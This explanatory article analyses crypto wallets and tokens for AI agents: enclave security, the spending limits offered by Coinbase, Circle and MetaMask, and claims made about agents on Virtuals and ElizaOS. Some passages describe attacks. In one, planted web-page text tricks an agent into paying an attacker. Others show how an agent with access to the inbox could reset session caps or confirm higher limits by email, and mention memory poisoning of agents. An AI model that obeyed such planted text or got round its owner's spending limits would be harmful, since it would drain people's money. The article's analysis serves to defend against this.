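Outsiders cannot rule out that a chip maker has built in a backdoor or would help a spy agency produce valid attestations for a fake enclave. The survey adds that such an adversary could not necessarily read an enclave already running. Intel seems unlikely to do this to a joke bot, but an agent with a large treasury would be a more tempting target.

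Physical access is a more ordinary worry. The enclaves in today's servers are designed to resist software attacks. According to the survey, Intel gave up some protection against physical attacks so that enclaves could cover far more memory. In the newer designs, including TDX, identical data produces identical encrypted data. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, exploits this using equipment attached to the connection between processor and memory. Phala wrote in 2024 that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with TEE_HEE, a claim that no longer looks right.

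The people with access to TEE_HEE's machine were best placed to carry out such an attack on it. They included the builders, who said they could unplug the machine. The enclave was supposed to shut the builders out, and nothing suggests that they tried such an attack.

Flashbots said that TEE.fail and two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, did not affect its products or require it to change its assumptions about attackers. The researchers had demonstrated TEE.fail on a laboratory copy of BuilderNet, a Flashbots system, but the firm objected that the copy did not represent the real system. That defence may be fair for a service on well-guarded machines, but it helps much less when the key must be hidden from the person who has the machine. In *Explore alternative TEE designs*, Flashbots acknowledges a need for "far superior solutions" to the enclaves now on sale.

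A partial remedy is to rent the machine from a cloud company that guards its data centres. Allen and colleagues describe recent work that ties an attestation to a registered machine in a secured building. Outsiders then have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker.

Software attacks have worked too. The survey's example is ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors that let an attacker extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations. *TeeDAO* (2026), a proposal for combining different makes of enclave, cites attacks on TDX from 2024 and 2025 that step through a protected program one instruction at a time. Manufacturers can fix flaws like these, but a fix does not help a wallet whose key has already leaked.

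### Later agents

*Setting Your Pet Brick Free* proposed a successor called Brick, which ran in Amazon's version of an enclave. It wrote its messages onto the Ethereum ledger so that X could not silence it. Brick's promoter listed three things that could stop it: a shutdown of the virtual machine, an empty wallet, or the end of Ethereum. Whoever held the Amazon account could presumably shut down the virtual machine. The promoter stayed anonymous, reasoning that a fully autonomous agent should have no creator, but anonymity only hides who can shut the agent down. The post includes an attestation from Amazon but not the program's source code, so a reader could confirm that some program ran in a genuine enclave but would learn little about what it did.

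Spore.fun, an experiment by Marvin Tong of Phala, used enclaves for a population of agents built with ElizaOS. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes its rules. An agent could produce two "children" once the nominal value of its token reached $500,000. If the value fell below a certain level, the agent "died" and its parent received whatever was left in its wallet. Token holders voted on what the children would be like. A case study by Hu and Rong, cited in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), calls these "sovereign AI agents" in its title. The term overstates their independence, since people vote on the agents' character and wrote the rule that empties their wallets. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) concludes that trust in Spore.fun ultimately rests on the hardware vendor, and lists breaking the enclave and poisoning the agents' memories as the attacks that remain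 possible.

Other companies offer the design as a service. Marino and Juels report that developers can run ElizaOS agents in the Oasis network's enclaves, and that at least one company was using Oasis to develop financial agents. Oasis' *TEEs and Web3* describes its framework as a way to run programs off the blockchain and verify them on it.

Phala sells a similar service, and tells customers that an agent's code cannot change "unless the developer redeploys a new signed build". A new build has a different hash, so anyone who verified the old one has to verify the new one too. If the new build can use the old build's key, a developer who cannot read that key can still take the money by deploying a program that sends it to her.

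Agents of this kind seem to be uncommon. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) reports interviews about ElizaOS and Virtuals, a platform where people had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. Interviewees thought few agents carried out advanced actions on their own, and the paper concludes that execution that is both autonomous and verifiable is still limited among the best-known agents.

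It is unclear whether TEE_HEE, Brick or any of the Spore.fun agents was still running in October 2026. An attestation from 2024 shows only which program was in the enclave when the hardware signed it. Proving that an agent was still running would take a newer attestation that included the wallet's address and something that did not exist earlier, such as the hash of a recent block. The published accounts of these agents contain no such attestation.

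## Wallets with spending limits

TEE_HEE's builders wanted a wallet that even they could not open, but most developers worry more that the agent will lose the money. An agent that buys data or makes small trades needs signatures but doesn't need to see the private key. Several companies therefore keep the key, sign transfers when the agent asks, and refuse any that break a spending policy, which is a set of rules that software checks before signing, such as a cap on the amount or a list of permitted recipients. Coinbase now works this way, but its first toolkit for agents was much less strict.

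### Where AgentKit's key was

Coinbase was promoting wallets for AI agents two months before AgentKit. According to its *Empowering AI agents with programmable MPC Wallets* (2024), agents can't get bank accounts, so they would need cryptocurrency to pay for things. The wallets used multi-party computation (MPC), which splits a private key so that two parties must cooperate to sign.

Coinbase released AgentKit on 8 November 2024. *Introducing AgentKit* (2024) says it was built on the company's software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code for creating wallets and sending transfers. Coinbase's *Wallet Types* compares the two kinds of wallet the SDK offered. In one, Coinbase and the developer each held part of the key, and setup took about ten minutes. In the other, the developer held the whole key and could start within seconds.

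The quicker kind was the default. A week after AgentKit's launch, John-peterson-coinbase (2024), in *Update README to Clarify Wallet Hydration + Doc Links*, added a note to the SDK's instructions saying so and making developers responsible for storing the keys. An agent whose developer accepted the defaults therefore didn't have the split key that Coinbase had advertised. Its wallet depended on a seed, a number from which software derives all the wallet's private keys. (A seed phrase does the same job in words.)

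The developer had to save the seed, or the agent would lose its wallet when the program restarted. One of the SDK's commands saved the seed to a file, a method Coinbase called insecure and suitable only for development. Developers could encrypt the file, but the encryption key was their API key, the access code the program used to log in to Coinbase. A thief who broke into the server would probably find both the file and the key.

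Two tutorials taught developers to use files anyway. In a guide on the documentation site Mintlify, a program built on AgentKit creates a wallet on its first run and saves it to local storage. The sample code defaults to a network that carries real money. The gaming company Nifty Island published a sample file with the seed in plain text, and warned readers not to use that seed because it had leaked. Two tutorials are too few to show how common such files were.

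The developer could read such a file, but so could anyone who got into her server, or an agent with a tool for opening files. The team behind Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, warns that a key in an agent's conversation can end up in logs or leak through other software. Coinbase did not have the seed of a developer-managed wallet. It also could not reliably block transfers, because the developer could export the keys and load them into another company's wallet software.

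### From a key to a login

Coinbase later replaced split keys with enclaves. According to its *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*, an Amazon enclave generates and uses each key, and nobody, including Coinbase, sees the unencrypted key.

On 11 February 2026 the company launched Agentic Wallets, which a user can add to almost any agent. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) called them the first wallet infrastructure built specifically for agents. Once the user logs in with an email address and a six-digit code, the agent can request transfers. The user can cap each payment and the total for a session.

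The agent's computer may still store codes worth stealing. A developer who uses Coinbase's enclave wallets through AgentKit gives the program an API key and a second code, the wallet secret. A thief with both could request signatures from Coinbase. But unlike a stolen private key, the codes work only while Coinbase accepts them, and each request must pass Coinbase's checks.

By July 2026, AgentKit used an enclave wallet by default, according to Coinbase's *Wallet Management*. Developers could still have the program read a raw Solana private key from its settings. Knowing that an agent uses AgentKit is therefore not enough to tell who can read its key.

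### One payment, step by step

Suppose a user tells her agent to send 20 USDC, worth about $20, to a supplier on Base. With the command-line version of Agentic Wallets, the payment goes roughly like this:

1. The model outputs a request to pay. The agent's program turns it into a typed command with the amount and the supplier's address, in the form given in Coinbase's *Quickstart*.
2. The wallet software compares the $20 with the cap on a single payment and with whatever remains of the session's cap. It refuses the request if either is too low.
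3. Coinbase checks the transfer against the US government's sanctions lists. It also runs a risk check called "know your transaction" (KYT), which blocks transfers that look high-risk.
4. The request goes to the enclave, which decrypts the private key, signs the transfer and returns it. The key stays inside.
5. Coinbase sends the signed transfer to Base and covers the network fee. After that, the transfer is as hard to reverse as any other.

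The exact order of the checks may differ. Coinbase says that the limits apply before any transaction and that sanctions screening happens before a transfer reaches the blockchain, so the enclave could sign before or after the screening. The most detailed account of the signing step, also by Coinbase, is about its wallets for developers' servers, where the enclave itself checks that the request carries the developer's authorization.

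None of these checks can detect whether the agent has been tricked. If a fraudster persuades the agent to pay $20 to a new address with no suspicious history, the enclave signs the transaction because the payment is within the limits and the address isn't on any list.

MetaMask, which makes a widely used wallet program, has added a check on what a transaction would do. Its *Architecture* describes a simulation that looks for failures and unexpected changes, followed by a scan for known threats. If the scan flags the transaction, or the user's policy requires her approval, the request waits until she responds by phone or email. MetaMask also offers to cover up to $10,000 a month in losses on eligible transactions that it had judged safe.

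### x402

Agentic Wallets can also pay through x402, the standard that web services use to charge programs. It is named after the web's status code 402, which means "payment required", just as 404 means "page not found". Websites hardly used 402 for decades because browsers had no standard way to pay.

Under x402, an agent might request a weather forecast from a server. The server responds with code 402, a price and an address. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached. The seller, or a service working for it, checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain, and the seller sends the forecast. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller or a card number. If the forecast is useless, the seller decides whether to give a refund.

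In February 2026 Reppel and Nickerson put x402's total at over 50 million transactions. The count comes from Coinbase, which created the standard. Because it is a count of payments, it is a poor guide to how much money changed hands or how many agents took part. One of Base's published sample requests sets up a service that charges one cent per request. At that price, 50 million payments would total $500,000. A single program can also make thousands of payments, some of them perhaps to a test service run by its own developer.

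### Splitting a key in two

Circle, which issues USDC, splits the key to each of its agent wallets into two shares, both of which are needed to sign. It calls this "2-of-2" and says the agent never sees the shares.

The mathematics is easiest to follow for the type of signature that Solana uses. Part of that signature is a number s, which is the remainder when k + e·d is divided by a large fixed number n. Here d is the private key, k is a random number used only for this signature, and e is calculated from the message and some public values.

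Suppose two parties hold shares d₁ and d₂, which add up to the key d. The first party picks a random number k₁ and calculates s₁ = k₁ + e·d₁. The second picks k₂ and calculates s₂ = k₂ + e·d₂. Adding s₁ and s₂ gives the same s as the whole key would give.

For example, suppose n is 101, the shares are 12 and 18, the random numbers are 3 and 4, and e is 5. The first party gets 3 + 5·12 = 63 and the second gets 4 + 5·18 = 94. The sum is 157, which leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 101. Using the whole key, 30, and k = 7 gives 7 + 5·30 = 157, so the remainder is again 56. The parties exchange only 63 and 94, and the random numbers hide the shares.

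Ethereum's usual signatures need a more complicated procedure, because their formula divides by k. The result is still one ordinary signature, which looks the same on the blockchain as one made by a single party.

Either party can block a transfer by refusing to take part, and a thief needs both shares to sign alone. But a thief may not need to steal the shares, because a second party that signs any request with the right API key gives little protection once that key has leaked. Coinbase warned users of its earlier split-key wallets that funds could be at risk if someone stole their API keys.

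### Rules on the blockchain

A developer can also keep the agent's money in a smart-contract account and write the spending limits into the contract's code. The account's owner can register a session key, a secondary key that can sign only certain transfers for a limited time. For example, she might allow the key to spend up to $25 per transfer and $100 in total until Friday.

The agent then signs requests with the session key, which can be stored in a file on its server. For each request, the contract checks the signature, the amount, the running total and the date. If a request breaks a rule, the computers that run the blockchain reject the transfer. A thief who copies the session key can take at most what remains of the $100, and the owner can cancel the key with another transaction.

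The main advantage of setting limits in a smart contract is that they don't depend on a company. Coinbase could in principle change how it enforces a session cap, and its service could go offline, but a contract keeps enforcing its rules as long as the blockchain runs. If the contract has no provision for changing the rules, even the owner can't raise the limit. But a contract can't contact the owner about an unusual payment, and it needs an outside source of prices to apply a dollar limit to ether. Mistakes in its code can also let money out of the wallet.

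EIP-7702, a recent addition to Ethereum, lets an ordinary address with a private key use a contract's code. MetaMask uses this to let an agent pay network fees out of the tokens it is sending. The original private key still has full control of the address, so rules written for a session key do not restrict anyone who has the original key.

### Who can raise the limit

With Agentic Wallets, the user sets the spending limits in the wallet's window, and Coinbase says that agents can't change them. The tools that Coinbase gives the agent don't let it change the limits, but an agent that can also operate the user's mouse and keyboard might be able to change them in that window.

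Circle limits an agent's wallet to 100 USDC a month by default. The user can replace this limit with four caps, on each transfer and on the totals for a day, a week and a month. To confirm a change, Circle sends a code to the email address for the agent's session. If the agent can read that inbox, it could confirm a higher limit without the user.

Circle's limits also have gaps. They cover only USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC, although the wallet can hold ether and other tokens. They apply only to requests sent through Circle, so they miss some withdrawals by "spenders", which are addresses that the owner has allowed to withdraw tokens later, up to a set amount. When the agent grants such an allowance, Circle counts the full amount against the limit, but a spender with an older allowance can still withdraw money without going through Circle.

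MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes two modes for the wallet. Guard Mode has lists of permitted addresses and networks, and a limit on how much can leave the wallet in any 24 hours. A payment outside these rules needs the user's approval. Beast Mode drops the lists and the limit, and asks for approval only when a transaction looks malicious or risky. The user has to approve a switch from Guard to Beast, but a switch back takes effect at once.

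How well approval protects the user depends on where the request goes. A user who signed in through the MetaMask phone app approves it there, on a device the agent probably can't use. A user who signed in through a browser gets a link by email, which is weaker protection if the agent handles her email. When a user first sets up a wallet, MetaMask also tells the agent to ask which mode she wants, but this relies on the agent following that instruction.

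Cobo, another wallet company, fixes the limits once the user and the agent activate an agreement, which Cobo calls a pact. A user who worries about being talked into a higher limit halfway through a task might prefer this, but it is less convenient if she set the limit too low.

All four companies can refuse to sign a transaction. Coinbase and Circle screen for sanctions, MetaMask holds back suspicious transactions, and Cobo rejects operations above the spending limit. Circle can also freeze the USDC in its wallets.

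### How $100 becomes $5,000

An agent might have $5,000 in its wallet, with limits of $25 per transfer and $100 per session. An attacker plants text on a web page that persuades the agent to send money to his address. The agent can make four transfers before it reaches the session limit, so the attacker gets $100. If the agent then has to wait for its owner to open another session, she has a chance to notice the theft.

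The agent can lose at most $100 per session, up to the $5,000 in the wallet. If it can open sessions itself, it can empty the wallet in 50 sessions with 200 transfers of $25. A session limit therefore protects the balance only if something outside the agent's control limits the number of sessions.

Coinbase's *authenticate-wallet*, a set of instructions for agents, includes the line "If you have access to email, you can authenticate the wallet yourself". Many people want an agent so that it can deal with their email. Coinbase's instructions leave it unclear whether a new login resets the session limit. If it does, an agent with access to the inbox could keep logging in and spending until the money ran out. Amazon Web Services' *SessionLimits* requires a maximum spend for each payment session, but that alone does not cap the number of sessions.

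A limit tied to the calendar or the clock avoids the problem. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* applies its cap to a rolling 24-hour window, so logging in again doesn't reset it. The table compares three ways of applying the $100 limit, with the $25 limit per transfer unchanged. It assumes that nobody notices the theft or approves a higher limit, and that a transfer takes ten seconds and a login takes twenty.

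| $100 limit applies to | Most the agent can lose on the first day | Time to lose all $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session, which the agent can open itself | $5,000 | 50 minutes |
| Any 24 hours | $100 | About seven weeks |
| Each month | $100 | About four years |

The limit per transfer matters much less. Cutting it from $25 to $5 would mean a program needed 1,000 transfers instead of 200 to move $5,000, which would slow it down by a couple of hours.

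If the owner adds a list of permitted recipients containing only three data suppliers, the wallet blocks any payment to the attacker, however many sessions the agent opens. The attacker can still get the agent to spend up to $5,000 on data the owner doesn't want, but she knows who has the money and can ask for it back.

The protection is weaker if a permitted recipient passes money on. For instance, if the list includes a trading contract, the attacker could persuade the agent to buy a worthless token that he is selling there. Circle, which has separate lists for contracts and recipients, also warns that an owner who permits the USDC contract without restricting recipients lets the agent grant an allowance to any spender, including a thief.

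A list also makes the agent less useful, because the agent can't pay a seller it has just found until the owner adds that seller. Coinbase offers a second version of Agentic Wallets with a looser restriction. It connects to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools, and Coinbase writes that agents using it can pay x402 services but can't send money to arbitrary addresses. This makes theft less direct, but it can't replace a list of trusted sellers, because anyone can set up an x402 service. An attacker could publish one, charge $25 for nothing and persuade the agent to buy it.

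### The label "self-custodial"

Reppel and Nickerson write that Agentic Wallets ensure "true self-custody". Circle and MetaMask also tell users that they retain custody. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a "self-custodial wallet, hosted by the wallet provider".

Users of Agentic Wallets don't hold their own keys, so the wallets don't provide self-custody in the usual sense. If the enclave works as intended, nobody can read the key, not even the user. She can log in to get a transfer signed, and so can anyone who has taken over her email account. Her agent can also get transfers signed during a session. Coinbase can block transfers, and advertises that it will block any that fail its screening. The user can stop the agent if it runs on her computer, while Coinbase can lock it out of the wallet but leave it running.

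The companies use the term more narrowly, to mean that they can't spend the money on their own. Circle says it cannot move funds without the user's authorization. This promise is valuable because an exchange can misuse the money it holds for customers, but the user still depends on the company for each signature.

The best argument for the label is that a user may be able to leave. Coinbase allows private keys to be exported from its enclaves to developers' software, encrypted in transit. Someone who has exported a key can still move the money if Coinbase later refuses to sign. But the company's spending limits don't apply to anyone who has the exported key. A user who wants to be able to leave and still limit the agent's spending has to store that key somewhere the agent can't reach.

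"Non-custodial" would be a fairer label if companies used it only to mean that they can't spend a user's money alone. For the user of a capped wallet, it matters more that the company can refuse a payment. That power is much of what she is paying for, because a wallet that no company could block would also pay an attacker in full.

### An agent with an exchange account

In June 2026 Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, a separate product from Agentic Wallets. It connects an agent to a person's existing Coinbase account. The agent has no wallet of its own, and Coinbase keeps the private keys, as it does for other customers.

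At launch the agent could trade cryptocurrency and derivatives. By October, Coinbase's documentation also covered US shares and x402 payments. An agent with access to a person's exchange account can do more damage than one with $5,000 in stablecoins, because the account may hold most of her savings.

The user can give the agent an isolated portfolio or let it use her main account. Coinbase compared the arrangement to "giving a gift card rather than handing over your bank account". The comparison was premature, because Coinbase said in the same announcement that exact rules on trade size and spending were coming "soon". An isolated portfolio with $100 in it resembles a gift card if the agent can't add money to it. The October documentation lists transfers between portfolios as something an agent can help with, so a user who wants a fixed limit needs to check which portfolios the agent can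 reach.

Coinbase also has a more cautious product, Coinbase Wallet MCP, which connects an assistant to a person's own wallet. Whenever the assistant tries to make a payment or a trade, the software returns a link where the owner can approve it. An attacker who misleads the assistant therefore still needs the owner's approval. The assistant also can't trade while the owner is asleep.

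## Agents sold as tokens

People who connect an agent to a Coinbase or MetaMask wallet usually risk their own money. Other projects sold the public tokenized agents, which are agents for which someone has issued a tradable token. The best known are Virtuals, a platform that began on the Base blockchain, and ai16z, an investment project that later took the name of its software, ElizaOS. Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is building the co-ownership layer for AI agents* (2024) described Virtuals as a way to "co-own" autonomous agents that "control live wallets". Buyers could easily conclude that a token gave them a share of the agent and its money.

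### How Virtuals launches a token

After reading Virtuals' smart contracts, Yan and ChappieOnChain described in late 2024 how a launch worked. A creator filled in the agent's purpose and personality on a website. The contracts then issued one billion placeholder tokens and sold them on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. Buyers had to pay in VIRTUAL, the platform's own token.

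Once the placeholders' nominal value reached $420,000, the agent could post on X. The contracts created a permanent token, which buyers could get in exchange for their placeholders. Whatever remained in the bonding curve went into a trading pool on Uniswap, an exchange that runs as smart contracts. A ten-year lock stopped anyone from withdrawing the pool's contents.

The lock prevents a founder from emptying the pool directly, but it doesn't stop large holders from selling into it. This type of pool sets prices by keeping the product of its two balances constant. Suppose it holds 42,000 VIRTUAL and 100 million agent tokens. The price is 0.00042 VIRTUAL per token, which values all one billion tokens at 420,000 VIRTUAL. If someone sells another 100 million tokens to the pool, its token balance doubles, so its VIRTUAL balance must halve. The seller gets 21,000 VIRTUAL, ignoring fees, but the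 price falls to a quarter of its previous level, which reduces the total paper value of the tokens by 315,000 VIRTUAL.

### An account controlled through an NFT

The launch also creates a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique token that represents the agent, and an account bound to it. Windle, Giang and colleagues (2023), in *ERC-6551*, proposed the standard for such accounts. The account is a smart contract, so it has no private key. In their sample code, a payment works like this:

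1. Someone sends the account a signed transaction with a recipient and an amount.
2. The account's code looks up which NFT it is bound to, and then which address holds that NFT.
3. If the transaction came from that address, the account makes the payment. If not, it rejects the request.

Whoever holds the NFT can therefore spend the account's money. If the holder sells the NFT, the buyer gets control of the account and everything in it. The seller doesn't have to hand over a key, and her own key no longer works on the account. The standard also lets developers write accounts that accept additional signers or refuse the NFT's holder.

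Windle and colleagues wanted to give every NFT the same rights as an Ethereum user, but an NFT is an entry in a contract and can't sign anything. An agent represented by an NFT can spend from the NFT's account only if the agent's program can use the key of the address that holds the NFT, or of another address that the account accepts. Binding the account to the NFT doesn't give the program access to either key.

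Code4rena's *Virtuals Protocol Findings & Analysis Report* (2025), an audit of the platform's contracts, shows that the launch code sent the NFT to an address called `_vault`. The code took the founder's address from the launch application, recorded it separately and made the founder a validator, someone who reviews proposed changes to the agent. The vault's address did not come from the application, which suggests that Virtuals chose it. Whoever controlled the vault could therefore command the account by default. The founder and the agent could do so only if they had access to the vault or if the account's code gave them permission.

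Auditors saw this code in April and May 2025, and individual agents may have had other arrangements. Still, it conflicts with Yan and ChappieOnChain's claim that "the AI agent itself" controls the account. They also reported that only one agent on Virtuals, a streaming character called Luna, could use a wallet, and that others would need a token value above 126 million to do the same. By 18 November 2024 people had issued 1,877 agent tokens on the platform, so nearly all the tokens belonged to agents that couldn't spend anything.

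Luna's data and money would survive a shutdown of its servers, but no program would be running to request a payment. The claim that Luna could carry on without its servers because its essential data was stored elsewhere was therefore also wrong.

### What token holders could vote on

Token holders could deposit their share of an agent's trading pool in return for votes that gave them some say over the agent. They could then delegate these votes to validators, who scored proposed changes to the agent's model, data, voice and appearance, but this was not the same as deciding what the agent did with its money.

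Even these votes were insecure. Code4rena found that an attacker could deposit the smallest possible amount in another holder's name, choose himself as that holder's delegate, and receive all of the holder's votes. By doing this to several large holders, he could gain a majority and submit a malicious proposal. Code4rena rated the flaw high-risk, while Virtuals marked it "informative".

### Virtuals' newer wallets

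Virtuals has since introduced EconomyOS, a set of services for agents that includes a different kind of wallet. According to Virtuals Protocol's *EconomyOS integration guide*, the wallets run on the servers of Privy, a wallet company, and "the creator has full ownership and custody". The creator holds the key that authorizes changes, and Virtuals says it can't withdraw funds or change who may sign.

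The agent's program signs requests with a secondary key stored in the computer's protected password store. Privy says that a human doesn't have to approve transactions individually. The creator can set spending limits, though, and Privy lists an error message for payments that exceed them. Adding another signer requires approval in a browser. According to Privy's general documentation, a signer can't export the wallet's private key, replace the owner or change the policies.

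An agent with this wallet can spend within its limits without the creator's involvement. The creator can remove the agent's signer at any time, and the money stays in the wallet. Virtuals may be right that it has no custody of these funds, but the creator controls them. People who bought the agent's token have no role in this arrangement.

### ElizaOS and its plugins

A developer can run ElizaOS on a computer of her choice, without a token or an NFT. An agent built this way can chat and post on social media, but it needs optional plugins to trade, such as one for Solana or another for Hyperliquid, a derivatives exchange. The developer chooses the plugins and gives the software access to a key. She can sign transfers herself unless she uses one of the more restrictive arrangements, such as an enclave.

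A project's use of ElizaOS is therefore weak evidence about who trades for it. A developer could run a chatbot on ElizaOS, manage a treasury from her own wallet and announce both under the agent's name. ai16z presented itself as an AI-based investment fund, and its treasury peaked at about $23 million. Anyone can see the holdings at the treasury's public address, but the address doesn't show whether an ElizaOS program, one person or several people could sign its transactions.

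### Token, treasury and control

Suppose an agent's treasury holds $1 million in ether, and the nominal value of all its tokens is $100 million. The developer controls the wallet and can spend the ether without owning any tokens. A buyer who owns 1% of the tokens can sell them at the trading pool's price, but may receive far less than their nominal value of $1 million. She can't make the wallet buy or sell anything, and she has no claim to 1% of the ether unless a contract or legal agreement gives her one.

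The token's price and the treasury's value can also move separately. The treasury still has its ether if traders lose interest and the token falls by 90%. When ether doubles in price, token holders benefit only if other traders then pay more for the token.

Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* says that an agent token doesn't automatically give its holder equity, software rights or a legal claim on revenue. However, a promotional article that Decentralised.co wrote with Virtuals described letting regular people "own shares in the autonomous machines", which readers would reasonably take to mean something like company stock.

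Holders more plausibly benefit indirectly. Yan and ChappieOnChain describe contracts that use fees to buy an agent's tokens and destroy them. If demand stays the same, a smaller supply should raise the price. But holders receive no payment and must find a buyer to profit.

Creators earn money more directly from trading fees. On Virtuals' standard route, people pay a 1% fee when they trade an agent's token, and normally 70% goes to the creator and 30% to Virtuals. The creator earns this whether or not the agent does anything useful. Forkast reports that users also pay for each request to an agent, and that these payments go to the agent's wallet. A creator who owns the wallet controls that money too.

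### How many agents traded?

The most detailed study of this market is *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, published by Yu, Zhao and Sui in May 2026. They screened more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects labelled as AI, narrowed these to the ones concerned with investment, and examined ten closely. Only three of the ten traded pooled funds. Four had public addresses where outsiders could watch the trades, but the researchers couldn't verify who had initiated them for any of the four.

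The ElizaOS team told interviewers that agents based on language models couldn't trade effectively without human insight. The team wanted to build a "trust marketplace" where people would supply information for agents to use. The Virtuals team said in its interview that most agents on its platform were basic connections to other services, and that successful agents had founders who understood trading and put their names to the project.

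Two interviews are a small sample, but both teams had a reason to exaggerate what agents could do, so their modest claims are fairly convincing. Their explanation of why some agents did better is less convincing, because they also had a reason to blame founders rather than their own software for poor results.

The researchers then compared the token values and treasuries of another set of ten agents, all built on ElizaOS or Virtuals. The table shows five of them. The last column divides the highest total value of each agent's tokens by the highest value of its treasury.

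| Agent or project | Platform | Peak token value | Peak treasury | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | ElizaOS | $2.7 billion | $23 million | 118 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | ElizaOS | $275 million | $172,000 | 1,600 |
| Vader AI | Virtuals | $143 million | $27,500 | 5,200 |
| Axelrod | Virtuals | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,100 |
| kotopia | ElizaOS | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | 1 |

The paper reports that the ratio of token value to treasury exceeded 10,000 for both Vader AI and Axelrod, but its own peak values give only about 5,200 for Vader AI. At Axelrod's peak, traders valued its tokens at $22.7 million, while its treasury never held more than $2,244. An agent's tokens could in theory be worth more than its treasury because people expect future income. Still, even 5,200 is far above the ratios the paper gives for large, established lending and trading services on blockchains, which are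 below 1.

### Who made money?

The researchers measured gains and losses for the 925,323 wallets that had held tokens from 11 projects on Solana. Seven of the projects came from the comparison of ten agents. The other four were Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO.

The calculation adds the profit on tokens a wallet has sold to the paper profit on those it still holds, and treats the oldest tokens as sold first. Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 150 at $2. It makes $100 on the first hundred and loses $50 on the next fifty, for a profit of $50. If the price then falls to 20 cents, the remaining fifty have lost $140, which leaves the wallet down $90 overall.

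By the end of February 2026, the holders had lost $191.7 million in total, while the treasuries had a combined paper gain of $34.3 million. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks. The market's decline accounts for only part of that drop, since SOL, Solana's own currency, fell by 54% from peak to trough during the main study period, October 2024 to November 2025.

The $191.7 million is a net loss, and the gains and losses behind it were much larger. The top 1% of profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. That implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion, so most of the money that some holders lost, on paper or in cash, matched gains by others. The top winners were 2,590 of the 259,016 wallets that made a profit, or fewer than 0.3% of all wallets in the study, although the paper's abstract calls them the top 1% of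 wallets.

Aiccelerate DAO accounts for roughly $166 million of the $191.7 million total net loss, although it had just under 10,000 wallets. Holders of the other ten projects together lost around $26 million. This breakdown is estimated by multiplying each project's average loss by its number of wallets. Truth Terminal's holders gained $24.1 million overall, even though its treasury showed a loss.

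A typical wallet lost very little. The median wallet lost $3.93 on ai16z and one cent on Truth Terminal. The largest median loss was $29.69, at Aiccelerate DAO. According to the abstract, median returns were negative on every platform, but the detailed results show $0.00 for two of them. Many people seem to have risked a few dollars for fun, while a much smaller number lost large amounts.

### How reliable are the figures?

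Yu, Zhao and Sui chose their first ten projects to cover different strategies and levels of openness, so "three out of ten" is not an estimate for the whole market. Their financial sample includes only projects with known treasury addresses and visible trading. It leaves out Virtuals, where people have to acquire VIRTUAL before buying any agent token, because the researchers couldn't tell which agent a holder of VIRTUAL meant to buy. The $191.7 million therefore includes no losses on Virtuals agents.

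A larger problem is that the researchers used each wallet's balance at the end of each day instead of its individual trades, and counted any increase as a purchase at that day's price. Someone who received 1,000 free tokens when they were worth $1 each, and kept them until they were worth 7 cents, would appear to have lost $930 despite having paid nothing. The same applies to tokens a project issued to its own team. One Aiccelerate wallet shows a loss of $56.7 million, but we can't tell from the balances alone whether its owner ever spent that much.

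The treasury gains are unreliable for a different reason. All ten agents in the comparison had among their main holdings at least one token with a total market value below $10 million. As with Truth Terminal's $43 million, the last price of such a token is a poor guide to what a large holder could get for it. The study also covers only one boom and its collapse.

Most passages in the paper put the holders' combined gains at their highest point at about $2.4 billion, but one says $3.85 billion. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so neither figure deserves much weight. Two of its authors work for Pantera, a firm that invests in cryptocurrency. This conflict of interest would normally push towards a more favourable verdict than the one they reached.

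The paper's wording on autonomy varies between versions and within one of them. That version's abstract says that many projects "do not yet provide clear evidence" of trading autonomously, but its conclusion says that most agents do not trade autonomously. The evidence supports the abstract's claim much better than the conclusion's. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* applied the finding to most platforms, but ten hand-picked projects cannot support that generalization.

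### Why a ledger can't show who is trading

Suppose a wallet advertised as an agent's buys $5,000 of a token. The blockchain entry would look the same whether the agent's language model chose the purchase, the developer typed the order herself, or a simple program she wrote years ago bought the token because its price fell below a certain level. It would also look the same if a stranger had tricked the agent, as researchers did when they planted false memories in ElizaOS agents.

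Other clues don't settle the question. Trading at all hours suggests software, but people used automated trading programs long before language models existed. An agent could publish its reasons before each trade, but a person might have written them or told the model what to conclude. For an account bound to an NFT, the ledger also shows which address held the NFT, but not who had the key to that address.

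The researchers found that the claim of autonomy was unproven for the four projects with public addresses, but they didn't find that people had secretly made the trades. A developer who uses an agent's trading to sell tokens should be the one to provide evidence of its autonomy, since she knows how the program works and buyers can't inspect it.

Even if an agent's trades have made money, a buyer deciding whether to rely on its future results needs to know whether a person's skill or a model's produced the past ones. If a person is choosing the trades, the buyer also needs to know whether that person is privately trading the same tokens.

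Yu, Zhao and Sui suggest several forms of proof, including signed logs that link each decision to a trade, and attestations from enclaves. A log signed only by the developer would still depend on the developer's honesty. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, point out that current methods can mathematically check a program with fixed rules against its specification, but not a language model with 13 billion parameters. Proving that a particular model produced a trade would be easier than proving that the model behaves as promised, but it wouldn't show who wrote the model's instructions.

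### The platforms in late 2026

Virtuals now promotes agents that sell services as well as agents with tokens. In its Agent Commerce Protocol, a smart contract holds the customer's payment in escrow until the customer or an evaluator accepts the work. Coin Bureau, which earns commissions from some of its links, reports about 2.28 million completed jobs and $4.08 million in total agent revenue by 7 October 2026. These are Virtuals' own unaudited figures, and they work out to about $1.79 per job before the cost of running the agents.

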